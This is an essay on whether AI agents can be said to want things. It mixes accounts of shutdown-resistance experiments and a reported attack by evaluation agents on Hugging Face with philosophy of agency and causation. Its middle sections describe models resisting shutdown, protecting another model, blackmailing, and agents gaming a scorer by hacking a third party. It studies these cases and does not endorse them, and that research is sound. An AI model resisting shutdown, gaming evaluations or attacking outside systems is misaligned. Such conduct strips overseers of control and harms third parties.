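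Experiments can show whether it matters how a researcher installs a goal. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which is roughly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which doctors have associated with protection from it. The effect of raising total cholesterol on the heart depends on which kind goes up. A goal might be similar. A researcher who always installs it with the same steering vector may reach only a few of the 600 patterns and will learn nothing about the rest. She could install the goal by a plain instruction in the prompt, by further training on invented documents as Højmark and colleagues did, and by steering, then lock the test file each time. If the agent looks for another way to make the test pass in every case, the goal explains its behaviour. If it does so only after the instruction, the way she installed the goal matters,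 and "it wants the test to pass" covers at least two different causes.

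## Agents that misbehaved in tests: which motive, and how could anyone tell?

A researcher who installs a goal in an agent knows what she tried to install, but people investigating an agent that has done something alarming must infer its motive from what it did and wrote. Researchers who disagreed about the shutdown experiments of 2025 narrowed their disagreement by running the experiments again with different wording. Investigators could not repeat the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, so the dispute over the agents' motives has relied almost entirely on the records.

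### Did the models want to survive?

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models, on learning they would be shut down before finishing a series of maths problems, prevented the shutdown and carried on. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggests in its full headline that they might be developing a "survival drive". Palisade's researchers listed survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions among the possible explanations, but thought these couldn't fully account for the results.

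*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that, of the 13 models, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and in 2% when told that this instruction took priority over any other.

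Live Science reports nearly the opposite result for Grok 4, a rise from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt, so the figures may come from different versions of the experiment. If so, the instruction's position made a large difference to Grok 4's behaviour. That is easier to explain if the model was weighing one instruction against another than if it wanted above all to survive.

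In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether unclear instructions, rather than self-preservation, could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with shutdown. The researchers read the text that the model wrote to itself before acting. When it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task, or at least avoid losing the answers it already had. The same user had told it to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more, so the researchers changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

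| What the prompt set up | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice interrupts the maths problems | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that a notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

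The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The 93% of runs that Gemini failed therefore include many in which it didn't fight the shutdown but just tried to save its answers or hand them in early. Palisade counted only the runs in which a model managed to answer further questions. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in samples of 500 runs.

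A drive to survive should have been clearest when the model learned that it would be wiped, but there was no sign of one. In the last row, the answers were already in, so staying switched on no longer helped with the task, and the resistance disappeared. Gemini apparently resisted shutdown only so that it could finish its work. The team concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive, though it leaves room for a mild preference.

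### Unclear orders, or orders that weighed too little?

A reader who commented on the DeepMind post thought it missed the point. People worry about shutdown because staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. In the commenter's view, the models saw that a shutdown would stop them from finishing and acted to prevent it when nothing clearly forbade them, and rewording the prompt worked because they currently care more about explicit instructions than about finishing.

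One of the researchers replied by separating a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a shutdown would stop the model from doing its current task. In the general form, training has produced a model that protects itself whenever it can. He thought instruction-following and the narrow form would produce exactly these results. The reader saw no real difference, because a model that noticed the same connection in more and more situations would end up protecting itself in general.

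Thorstad disputes the step from "useful" to "likely". An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and some may conflict with staying on. Showing that survival would serve one of its goals therefore doesn't show that it will try to survive. The rewording experiments look like an example, since the models had a reason to avoid the shutdown but stopped acting on it when they had a stronger reason not to.

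But ambiguous instructions are a different explanation from the model giving its task more weight than the instruction. If the instructions were ambiguous, a clear statement of what the user wants should end the resistance. If the model understood them but gave the task more weight, a clear statement will help only as far as the model gives weight to such statements. The results for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini fit either explanation. Grok 4's 67% fits unequal weights better, because by then the prompt had said that the shutdown should go ahead at the expense of the task. Even so, an instruction that looks clear to its author can leave something out. The DeepMind team noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, and they had to tell it to keep asking for the next problem.

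Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of failures under the original instructions and in 89% of the 160 or so failures that remained after the warning. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. A model that thinks it is meant to get round the notice isn't trying to survive, and it doesn't believe it is disobeying anyone.

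According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress how important its goal was. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language, but in their experiments Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another model, one it had a history of friendly dealings with, in 99.7% of trials. Neither a drive for self-preservation nor eagerness to finish a task obviously predicts this. DeepMind's explanation may be right about Palisade's experiment without covering every similar case. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, which describes a one-week replication, ends with the question of whether resistance would return if the stakes were higher but the instructions stayed clear.

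### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills, but they joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The early explanation was that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the answers. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* describes them as looking for the answer key to an exam they were failing. OpenAI later described the agents as looking for ways to solve the challenges it had set, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

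Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the program that would score the agents' work, not to steal answers.

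Their best evidence is that the agents didn't need the answers. Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But the instructions said they would fail if they got an answer by any route except the intended one, and after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would check their records. OpenAI had in fact never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting those answers.

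This comes close to a natural experiment. If someone breaks into an office to steal the exam answers, we expect him to stop once he has them. The agents had the answers and went on, so we can explain what they did next by a desire to get past the scorer, but not by a desire for the answers.

The argument is a little weaker than it looks, because "the answer" could mean either the final answer or a worked solution. The agents had the final answers, but not a worked example of reaching them in the intended way, which other agents' records might have contained. They could therefore still have wanted worked solutions. That motive makes less sense for the many agents that were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They were often right, since the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the targets couldn't be beaten in the intended way.

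The other main evidence is what the agents wrote before they acted. The investigators used their own AI agents to label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 had both labels. As with the woman who wants both to greet her friend and to attract the waiter, finding that an agent had a reason doesn't show that it acted on it. When the analysing agents had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the labels carefully.

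One coordinating agent's behaviour points the same way. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs used in the test. When other agents found no sign of a connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if the attack had been only a means. Other agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, but hoped to come across something interesting and share it.

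Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models that took part in the incident. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Such a reader will tend to report an agent's stated reason as its real one. The investigators also couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't rerun anything. The investigation did not cover how training had led to the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues add that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

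The 700 agents that joined the attack also do not provide 700 separate pieces of evidence, because they read each other's messages. If one wrote that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer, hundreds of others could have picked up the reason along with the plan.

### The quarrel over human terms

Hurley (2026) recounts in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in "plain English" on 29 August 2026. Patel described the agents as a series of civilisations, speculated about the frustration they felt, called the end of a run a death, and compared two coordinating agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The next day Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". He objected that the agents are lines of code, which don't feel emotions, want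 things or figure things out. Marcus (2026) agreed with Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

Olson argues similarly in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. One agent wrote of an "emotional check" and a gut feeling before it risked its own task, but Olson sees no evidence that it experienced any emotion. She thinks using words like "wanted" assumes sentience without argument, and that stories about rogue agents distract from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had seen months earlier. She compares Patel's language to describing a virus as conspiring against the body.

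Seth and Olson have good grounds for what they say about frustration and death. Neither the records nor a rerun could show that an agent felt frustrated. But saying that an agent "wanted to get past the scorer" doesn't imply that it felt anything. Olson's comparison with a virus also leaves out that these agents acted on something false they had read about the scorer, whereas nobody can change what a virus does by telling it how the immune system works. Olson prefers OpenAI's explanation, which was reward hacking together with extreme persistence on hard tasks. But an agent has to persist at something, and here it was getting a good score, so her alternative is nearly the same attribution in drier language.

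Patel told his critics that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when the behaviour is hard to understand without it. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, turns this into an argument about prediction, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. People say that Amazon wants something without thinking that the company has feelings, and they say that Hamlet wants justice although he is only words on a page. According to Goedecke, someone who thinks of AI agents as roughly human-like will expect them to divide up work, help each other and make sacrifices for the group, while someone who thinks of them as programs that remix text needs a new theory for each of these behaviours.

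Part of this is convincing, because people who expected agents to behave somewhat like clever humans have often been less surprised than people who didn't. But Goedecke counts arguing and refusing to cooperate as human-like too, so the explanation fits both cooperation and refusal and predicts neither. The records also make the sacrifices look less heroic. Some agents risked their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, but several had reasoned that their own chances were already poor. They might have risked much less for the group if they had still expected to pass.

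Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, accepts the question of what a model is trying to do and often asks it himself, but he criticises people in the industry who ask nothing else. Using Dennett's design stance, we can also explain where the "trying" came from.

Salvaggio can cite many facts about the design of the agents and their test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and set many of them tasks that couldn't be done. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. These facts also support predictions, such as that far fewer agents would have misbehaved if every task had been solvable. As with the sycophantic chatbot, both stances can be right, but the facts about design are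 more useful to whoever designs the next test. Salvaggio also worries that talk of intentions moves the blame from the company to the machine. Goedecke answers that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had attacked Hugging Face, people could have blamed OpenAI without denying that the interns had minds.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing in *The Economist*, offer a rival to the claim that the agents wanted a pass. They think of AI agents as animated storybooks. A model has absorbed an enormous number of stories, works out what to do partly by telling itself what some character would do, and can slide from one character to another. In their example, an agent had apparently paused after realising what it was taking part in, but rejoined the attack after seeing a message from another agent that said "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Farrell and Shalizi think the message moved it onto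 a different narrative track.

The message may also have affected the agents by giving them information. An agent that wanted to know about the scorer, and was holding back until the others agreed, would have had a reason to act when the message arrived. A test could distinguish the two readings by giving paused agents the same permission in flat language with no deadline. If only the dramatic version got them to act, that would favour the storybook reading.

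A motive that comes from stories is still a motive. Farrell and Shalizi mention Anthropic's conclusion that one of its models used blackmail in an experiment because of internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. They also mention that Achilles inspired Alexander the Great, and nobody infers from this that Alexander didn't want to conquer Persia. Saying that the model was acting out a story differs from saying that it wanted the outcome only where the two predict different behaviour. Mainly, an agent playing a part should drop its aim when the part changes, even if its prospects of a good score stay the same.

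### If someone had told them the truth

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that the intentional description implies a testable counterfactual: the agents would have stopped if someone had told them the truth about the grader.

On the intentional description, the agents wanted to pass and believed they couldn't without learning how to satisfy the scorer. If so, learning that the scorer only compares answers should end the attack, since they could hand in their answers and finish. If they were merely in the habit of pressing on when blocked, or of joining whatever their peers were doing, the news should make little difference. Because the intentional description predicts a different response to the news, it has causal content by the same standard as the colleague's remark about the coding agent. We can't tell from the records which response would have occurred, because nobody in them tells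 the agents how the scorer works.

Telling the agents one more fact would also show which pass they were after. Suppose a researcher tells some agents that only the final answer counts, and tells others that their task has no intended solution but says nothing about the scorer.

- An agent that wants a good score should stop in the first case. In the second it should go on trying to get past the scorer.
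- An agent that wants to solve the task properly should keep working on it in the first case, because an answer obtained by a trick was never what it wanted. In the second it has nothing left to look for.
- An agent that wants to help the others should pass the news on in either case, and stop only when they no longer need help.
- An agent that is playing a hacker has no particular reason to change course in either case.

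Real agents probably had mixtures of these motives, so researchers rerunning the tests would look for differences in how many agents stopped, not for a single motive that explains every case.

A proper rerun would take place in a sealed copy of the test, with an imitation of the outside company. The researcher would randomly assign whole groups of agents to each version, because agents that share messages would pass on what they had learned. If she told four groups the truth and not the other four, and only the uninformed groups attacked, the chance of random assignment alone producing that split would be 1 in 70. She would also give the uninformed groups a different true statement about the scorer, of equal length, in case any mention of it made agents behave better.

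How she told them would also matter. "Nobody checks how you got the answer" could sound like permission to cheat, which might change the agents' conduct for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about scoring. It would also contradict the original instructions, so the agents might not believe it. Since their false belief came partly from a paper they had read, she could tell them the truth by correcting the paper, and remove the false sentence from the instructions in every group.

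If the informed agents stopped, the intentional description would have passed a test it could have failed, much as DeepMind's explanation did when Gemini complied with the reworded prompt. This would be strong evidence that the attack depended on what the agents believed about the scorer. But like other results under changed circumstances, it wouldn't show that anything inside the agents represented a pass from the scorer.

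If the informed agents carried on, that would count against the description, but it wouldn't refute it for the actual events. The wish for a pass might have driven the attack in July even if the wish to help the others would have been enough without it. It would help to tell agents the truth only after they had joined. If they then stopped, the belief had been keeping them going as well as getting them started.

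The rerun also needs a suitable model. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The rest ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Persistence is one of the rival explanations, so a result from Sol, the less persistent model, would only partly apply to the internal one.

### Can written reasoning be evidence of a cause?

Unless the tests are rerun, most of what anyone knows about these motives comes from what the agents wrote. But what an agent wrote may come before the act without causing it, as a barometer falls before a storm. And if Farrell and Shalizi are right, the reasons it gave may belong to the character and not to whatever chooses the actions.

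Written reasoning has an advantage as evidence of motive over the explanation a person gives afterwards. A language model computes its next action from text that includes the reasoning it has written, so that reasoning could have caused the action, though this doesn't show that it did.

The agents also don't seem to have written their reasoning to impress the scorer. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents that worried about how their recorded actions would look showed no interest in changing their recorded thoughts, although a scorer reading the whole record would have seen those too. This makes it less likely that the agents deliberately staged their reasoning, but the reasoning could still be inaccurate, since people can be sincere and wrong about why they did something.

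In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's written reasoning suggested that the conflict between its task and the shutdown was causing the trouble. The researchers then removed the conflict in two different ways, and the trouble stopped both times. Those changes are the evidence that the conflict was a cause, and they would be just as good evidence if the researchers had got the idea elsewhere. The reasoning was still very useful because it helped the researchers choose which change to try, when the prompt could be reworded in endless ways. It didn't show whether *writing* about the conflict had played any part.

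To find out whether an agent's written reasoning affects what it does, a researcher would have to change the writing. She could stop the agent just after it wrote that the scorer would read its record, replace that sentence with the claim that the scorer looks only at the answer, and let the agent continue 20 times. In another 20 runs she would replace the sentence with a paraphrase, to check that editing alone had no effect. If the agent joined the attack after the paraphrase but not after the new claim, then what it had written about the scorer helped produce its behaviour.

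If the agent joined either way, the sentence might have been only a symptom, or the agent might have reread the paper, which was still in its context, and formed the same belief again. To tell which, she would have to correct the paper too. The 1,300 records contain the raw reasoning, so the right sentences wouldn't be hard to find. But for most of the records she would also need the internal model, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

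## A living organism and an AI agent: must the goal be the system's own?

A thrush turns over dead leaves to find worms without anyone having given it the task, whereas the coding agent opens files and reads error messages because a user asked it to repair a project. Many people think this difference separates wanting something from merely working towards it. If they are right, the colleague's remark that the agent wants the test to pass could be false even if an inner state representing the test passing causes every edit.

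The two cases look more alike once the work has begun, because both involve sub-goals. The thrush hops to the damp corner by the hedge because worms live there. The agent may decide to install a missing library first, which the user never mentioned. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such a sub-goal belongs to the agent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which surveyed 272 experts in rounds and showed them one another's views in between. One expert discussed harm that probably came from a system carrying out an item on a checklist it had written for itself, to serve a larger human goal such as migrating a database. The expert counted the item as an AI goal that conflicted with a human goal. Another held that harm comes from human values imprinted in the model, not from goals of its own.

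An article in The Conversation in November 2026 held that an AI's sub-goals have no meaning apart from human aims. That could be true without implying anything about causes. If a man goes out to buy eggs for his neighbour, his errand makes sense only because the neighbour wants them. But his own aim of buying eggs takes him to the shop, and if he forgot it on the way he would end up somewhere else.

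### Where a purpose comes from

The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks the thrush and the agent differ deeply. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, summarises his paper in *Mind & Language*. He grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that people impose those purposes on them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. In nature, he says, purposes arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that is absent from current AI systems, even those that start to pursue goals nobody intended.

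An unintended goal can still count as imposed. A homing missile that locks on to the wrong ship is heading for a target nobody chose, but engineers built it to home in on ships. Similarly, no developer wants the coding agent to tamper with tests, but it may do so because a developer rewarded it for passing them.

*Interrogating artificial agency* describes biological accounts of agency, on which an organism's goals are its own because they arise from their role in keeping it alive. The thrush stays alive by eating the worms it searches for. The coding agent, by contrast, keeps running for as long as somebody pays for the computer, whether or not the test passes. Almendros (2024) makes a related argument that large language models aren't autonomous agents because a model isn't the product of its own activity.

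One might object that the thrush didn't choose its goal either. Natural selection gave it a taste for worms, just as training gave the agent a tendency to seek passes. The usual reply is that natural selection has no aims, so the thrush isn't serving anyone else's aims. But a creature's purposes can't be external just because its maker had an aim. A farmer may breed and train a sheepdog entirely for herding, and the dog still eats for its own sake. The biological accounts fit this case well, because eating keeps the dog alive and herding mostly benefits the farmer.

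Shea doesn't think that only living matter could have purposes of its own. He sees tiny hints that AI systems are heading that way, and he thinks people could choose to keep developing them as powerful tools instead. *Artificial Id* (2026) describes one possible step towards AI systems with their own purposes. Its experiments produced an adaptive drive without giving the adaptive controller any task-specific objective, but it attributes agency only to a lasting process involving a population and its bodies, not to the temporary controller in any one body. It proposes connecting such a drive to a system that can reason about anything, which nobody has yet tested in this design. In today's agents, software outside the model still organises the objectives and decides when to continue or stop. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likewise found no software agents that set their own goals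 without an overall goal from their developers.

The sceptic's case is weaker if it rests only on the agent being an artefact. *Machine Intentions* reports the sceptic's view that a machine can't act of its own accord because its design specification completely determines its purpose. This describes an alarm clock well, but nobody specified that the coding agent should change the expected answer in a test file, and its developers may have discovered the habit only by watching it.

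### The worth of an unrewarded step

Patrick Butlin, also a philosopher, asks what it takes to have goals at all, a less demanding question than Shea's. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. In Butlin's example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Because a state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, learning connects that state to pecking. The state now causes pecking partly because of what it indicates. Dretske concluded that the bird's pecking is an action, governed by something like a thought.

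Butlin objects that this is too broad. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, also learned to connect inner states with outputs because of what those states indicate, yet it pursues no goals. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the network is given the correct answer after each attempt, and its answer to one photograph did not affect which photograph came next.

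In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect what it meets next, and it gets a reward and not a correct answer. Butlin argues that systems trained this way are agents because the training is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how useful a step is for getting rewards later. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

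R + γ · Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on future rewards, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a simulated thrush learns this way. It lifts a leaf, which brings no reward, and then eats the worm underneath, which brings a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment moves the estimate by half of the expression above. The first time, the estimate for lifting stays at 0 and the estimate for eating rises to 0.5. The second time, the expression for lifting is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. Lifting a leaf has become a sub-goal for the simulated thrush, although it has never itself brought a reward.

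Butlin therefore thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on its history as well as its present dispositions. Someone could record what the simulated thrush does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy would lift the same leaves, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to the results of lifting leaves. He also holds that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights, but Kenton and colleagues generally deny this.

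Butlin argues that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. During that training its predictions don't affect which words come next, so it can't learn to write one word for the sake of a later one. He adds that even a model that considered possible later words would not be an agent if it did so only to improve its next prediction. This is a reason to hesitate before calling a planned rhyme a goal. A coding agent is different if developers have also trained it by reinforcement learning on long tasks, where each command changes the files it sees next and the reward depends on the result.

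Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further for systems that use a model of their environment to search through the possible results of their actions. He says it may be reasonable to say they act for reasons. Shea could accept all this, because an agent in Butlin's sense may still get its reward from somebody else.

### Does a goal's origin change what it does now?

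Suppose one laboratory trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing tests. A second laboratory trains a network by supervised learning to imitate the first, and by chance it ends up with exactly the same weights. Only the first is an agent by Butlin's definition, but the two respond identically to every prompt, locked file and steering vector. No experiment on the finished systems could show that a state representing a pass produces the edits in one but not the other.

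Dretske distinguished a triggering cause, which sets off a piece of behaviour, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger leads to that behaviour. The sight of a red pellet triggers the bird's pecking, and its past meals explain why the sight leads to pecking rather than flight. The two laboratories' networks have the same triggering causes but different structuring causes. So if "the agent wants a pass" partly means that past passes made the agent what it is, the remark states a causal fact about the past, beyond the agent's present workings. To test it, an engineer would have to repeat the training without rewarding passes.

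"Imposed from outside" can also mean that a goal depends on outside input now. Changing the user's message can change the coding agent's goal at once, and one added sentence was enough to stop Ozer and Nti's agents cheating. No instruction would make a hungry thrush stop looking for food. An experimenter can measure this causal difference by varying the instructions, but it doesn't coincide with the difference in origin. Training could fix an aim in a model's weights so firmly that no instruction removes it, and the aim would still have come from outside. A soldier with purposes of his own may still attack or retreat entirely on someone else's orders.

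A sub-goal can even outlast the aim it served. If the designers of the simulated thrush froze its estimates, the thrush would keep lifting leaves after the worms had gone, just as the red device would keep turning left. The sub-goal's effect on the thrush's movements would then no longer depend on the worms, though any meaning it had might.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea also proposes a mark of agency that concerns how a system works now. He argues that agents need some way of keeping their goals from undermining one another. In his example, he holds back at a buffet because he cares what his friends think of him, and it would be self-defeating to hold back at one moment and gorge himself the next. Accounts based on patterns of behaviour, such as Dennett's, automatically require some coherence, since without it there would be no pattern. Accounts based on real inner representations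 have to add coherence as a further condition, because a system could contain several goals and switch between them erratically. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and thinks that a system needs more of it as its ways of choosing become more complex.

A researcher could apply this to the coding agent by making the wish for a pass conflict with the user's request for honest work, in many tasks and wordings, and checking whether the agent trades one off against the other at a steady rate. The result would help her predict what the agent will do next better than a history of its training would.

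### The agent as a cause

Neither Shea's nor Butlin's account requires an agent to be a cause in addition to the events inside it. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, note that people often credit living things with a special causal power over themselves. The philosophers who take this idea furthest say that when the woman at the party raises her arm, *she* causes it to rise, and that this is not shorthand for one of her wants, beliefs or brain events causing it. On this account, called agent causation, willing an outcome adds more to the regularities of behaviour than it does on any other account.

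Thomas Reid gave agent causation its classic form in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He thought that a cause in the strict sense is a being with the power to produce an effect and the power not to produce it, and that only a being with will and some understanding can have such power. On his view, heat and pressure are "causes" only in the looser sense that they regularly come before certain effects. Reid accepted something close to Hume's picture of causation for lifeless matter but rejected it for people.

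Roderick Chisholm revived the view in "Human Freedom and the Self" (1964). He borrowed an example from Aristotle, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. Events in the man's brain cause events in his muscles, which move the hand. Chisholm held that the man himself caused some event in this series, and that no other event made him cause it. Richard Taylor defended agent causation in *Action and Purpose* (1966) but rejected acts of will. On his account, the woman moves her arm without performing a volition that moves it. This avoids Ryle's regress, because a person isn't an act, and it makes no sense to ask whether a person was voluntary.

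Chisholm himself asked how the man's causing a brain event differs from the event's simply happening. He answered that in the first case the man caused it, and that there is nothing more to say. He added that those who believe in ordinary causes face the same problem, since they have to say how one event's causing another differs from its merely coming first. A follower of Hume would accept the parallel and conclude that neither kind of cause involves anything beyond regularity. In *Agent causation*, Timothy O'Connor instead treats the idea of one thing producing another as basic, and regards causation by agents and causation by events as two kinds of it.

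C. D. Broad made the best-known objection in a lecture of 1934. The woman raises her arm at ten o'clock, but she has existed for forty years. If she is the whole cause of the movement, why did it happen at ten and not earlier? Something must have changed, such as her friend coming through the door. But that change is an event, and the event then seems to be the cause.

Defenders have several replies.

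- The friend's arrival gave the woman an opportunity and a reason, without making her act. She had the power to raise her arm at any time after that, and she used it at ten. This is close to O'Connor's view. A critic will ask why she used it at ten and not a second later.
- Some effects have no cause that fixes their timing. A radium atom may last for centuries and then decay, and according to the usual reading of physics nothing happened just before to explain why it decayed then. This shows that Broad demanded too much. It doesn't help much with the woman, whose timing was not arbitrary in the way an atom's is.
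- Randolph Clarke proposed that the agent and the events cause the act together. Her seeing her friend accounts for the timing, and her own causing makes the act up to her. It is then hard to say what would have been different if the events had acted alone.
- Perhaps things in general are causes, and events only derivatively so. A stone breaks a window by hitting it, and the hitting has a time. The woman likewise causes things by doing something at ten. But this makes her a cause in the same way as the stone, and Reid wanted more than that.

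Broad's objection would be worse for the coding agent, because it is unclear which lasting thing would be the cause. The weights file lasts for months but does nothing until somebody runs it. A single run lasts for minutes or days, and thousands of runs can share the same weights.

Another question is what such a cause could do. A random-number generator picks each token according to the odds the network computes. If the generator starts from the same stored number, as engineers sometimes arrange, and the prompt is the same, the same tokens come out every time, so earlier events settle each choice. If the generator were instead driven by radioactive decay, earlier events would leave the choice open, and somebody could propose that the agent makes it.

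We could test this by running the agent 10,000 times when the network gives the edit a probability of 0.9. If the agent makes the edit in 97% of runs, something other than the computation and the random draw is affecting the result, and engineers would look for a fault before considering free will as an explanation. If it makes the edit in about 90% of runs, its supposedly free choices have matched odds that a calculation fixed in advance. Derk Pereboom has called the corresponding match between people's free choices and the laws of physics a wild coincidence. A defender of such choices could reply that the odds express the agent's own inclinations, but then we could not use the number of runs to distinguish an agent that chooses from a program that draws a random number.

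The claim that a coding agent wills an outcome in Reid's or Chisholm's sense goes far beyond the evidence and is probably false. Pereboom's argument also threatens the claim that the woman is an agent cause, if chemistry fixes the odds of what her nerve cells do. People who deny agent causation to machines because machines run on mechanisms should expect the same reasoning to be applied to brains.

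### Asking for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe explained acting for an end without treating the agent or anything in it as a special cause. In *Intention* (1957), she held that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as asking for a reason, applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person honestly answers "I didn't know I was doing that".

An answer can also give a cause that isn't a reason. Someone who knocked a cup off a table may explain that he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. The face caused the accident, but it wasn't his reason for doing anything. If he says instead that he did it to annoy his host, he is stating his aim.

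Anscombe's main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "why?" gives a wider description of the same movements. On her account, we don't need to look for a mental event that came before the pumping, because the answers show the order already in what he does. Davidson replied that a man may have a reason and not act on it, so the "because" in an explanation of his action must still refer to a cause.

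The coding agent's steps have an order of this kind. It opened the file to change the expected answer, and it changed the answer to get a pass. It can also reply when a user asks why. Whether the reply is a reason in Anscombe's sense depends on how the agent knows what it is doing. She thought that people know their own intentional actions without observing them. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

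Before it acts, the agent may write "I will change the expected value". This works like a shopping list, because if the agent then changes something else, the mistake is in the action. Afterwards, it can rely only on the text of the run to tell what it did. A researcher could give it the log of a different agent's run, presented as its own, and ask why it took those steps. If it gives fluent reasons for things it never did, then when it talks about its past it is in the position of the detective who records what the shopper buys.

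People would not do perfectly on such a test either. In a study published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the volunteers didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had actually rejected. But the woman at the party doesn't need to consult a record to know that she is waving to her friend.

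Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions, although they can't answer questions. A cat crouches and creeps forward in order to catch a bird. When a creature doesn't speak, we have to infer this relation of means to end from its movements. So our evidence is again a pattern of behaviour like those Dennett described, which a thrush, a cat and a coding agent can all show.

### Causes as means

Some philosophers have tried to explain causation in terms of agency. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished doing something from bringing something about. A man who cools a room by opening a window does the opening and brings about the cooling. Von Wright held that to think of the open window as a cause of the cooling is to think that one could cool the room by opening the window.

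Menzies and Price proposed that one event causes another if a free agent could use the first as an effective means to the second. By this definition, a falling barometer needle does not cause a storm, because freely choosing to bring the needle down would not make a storm any likelier.

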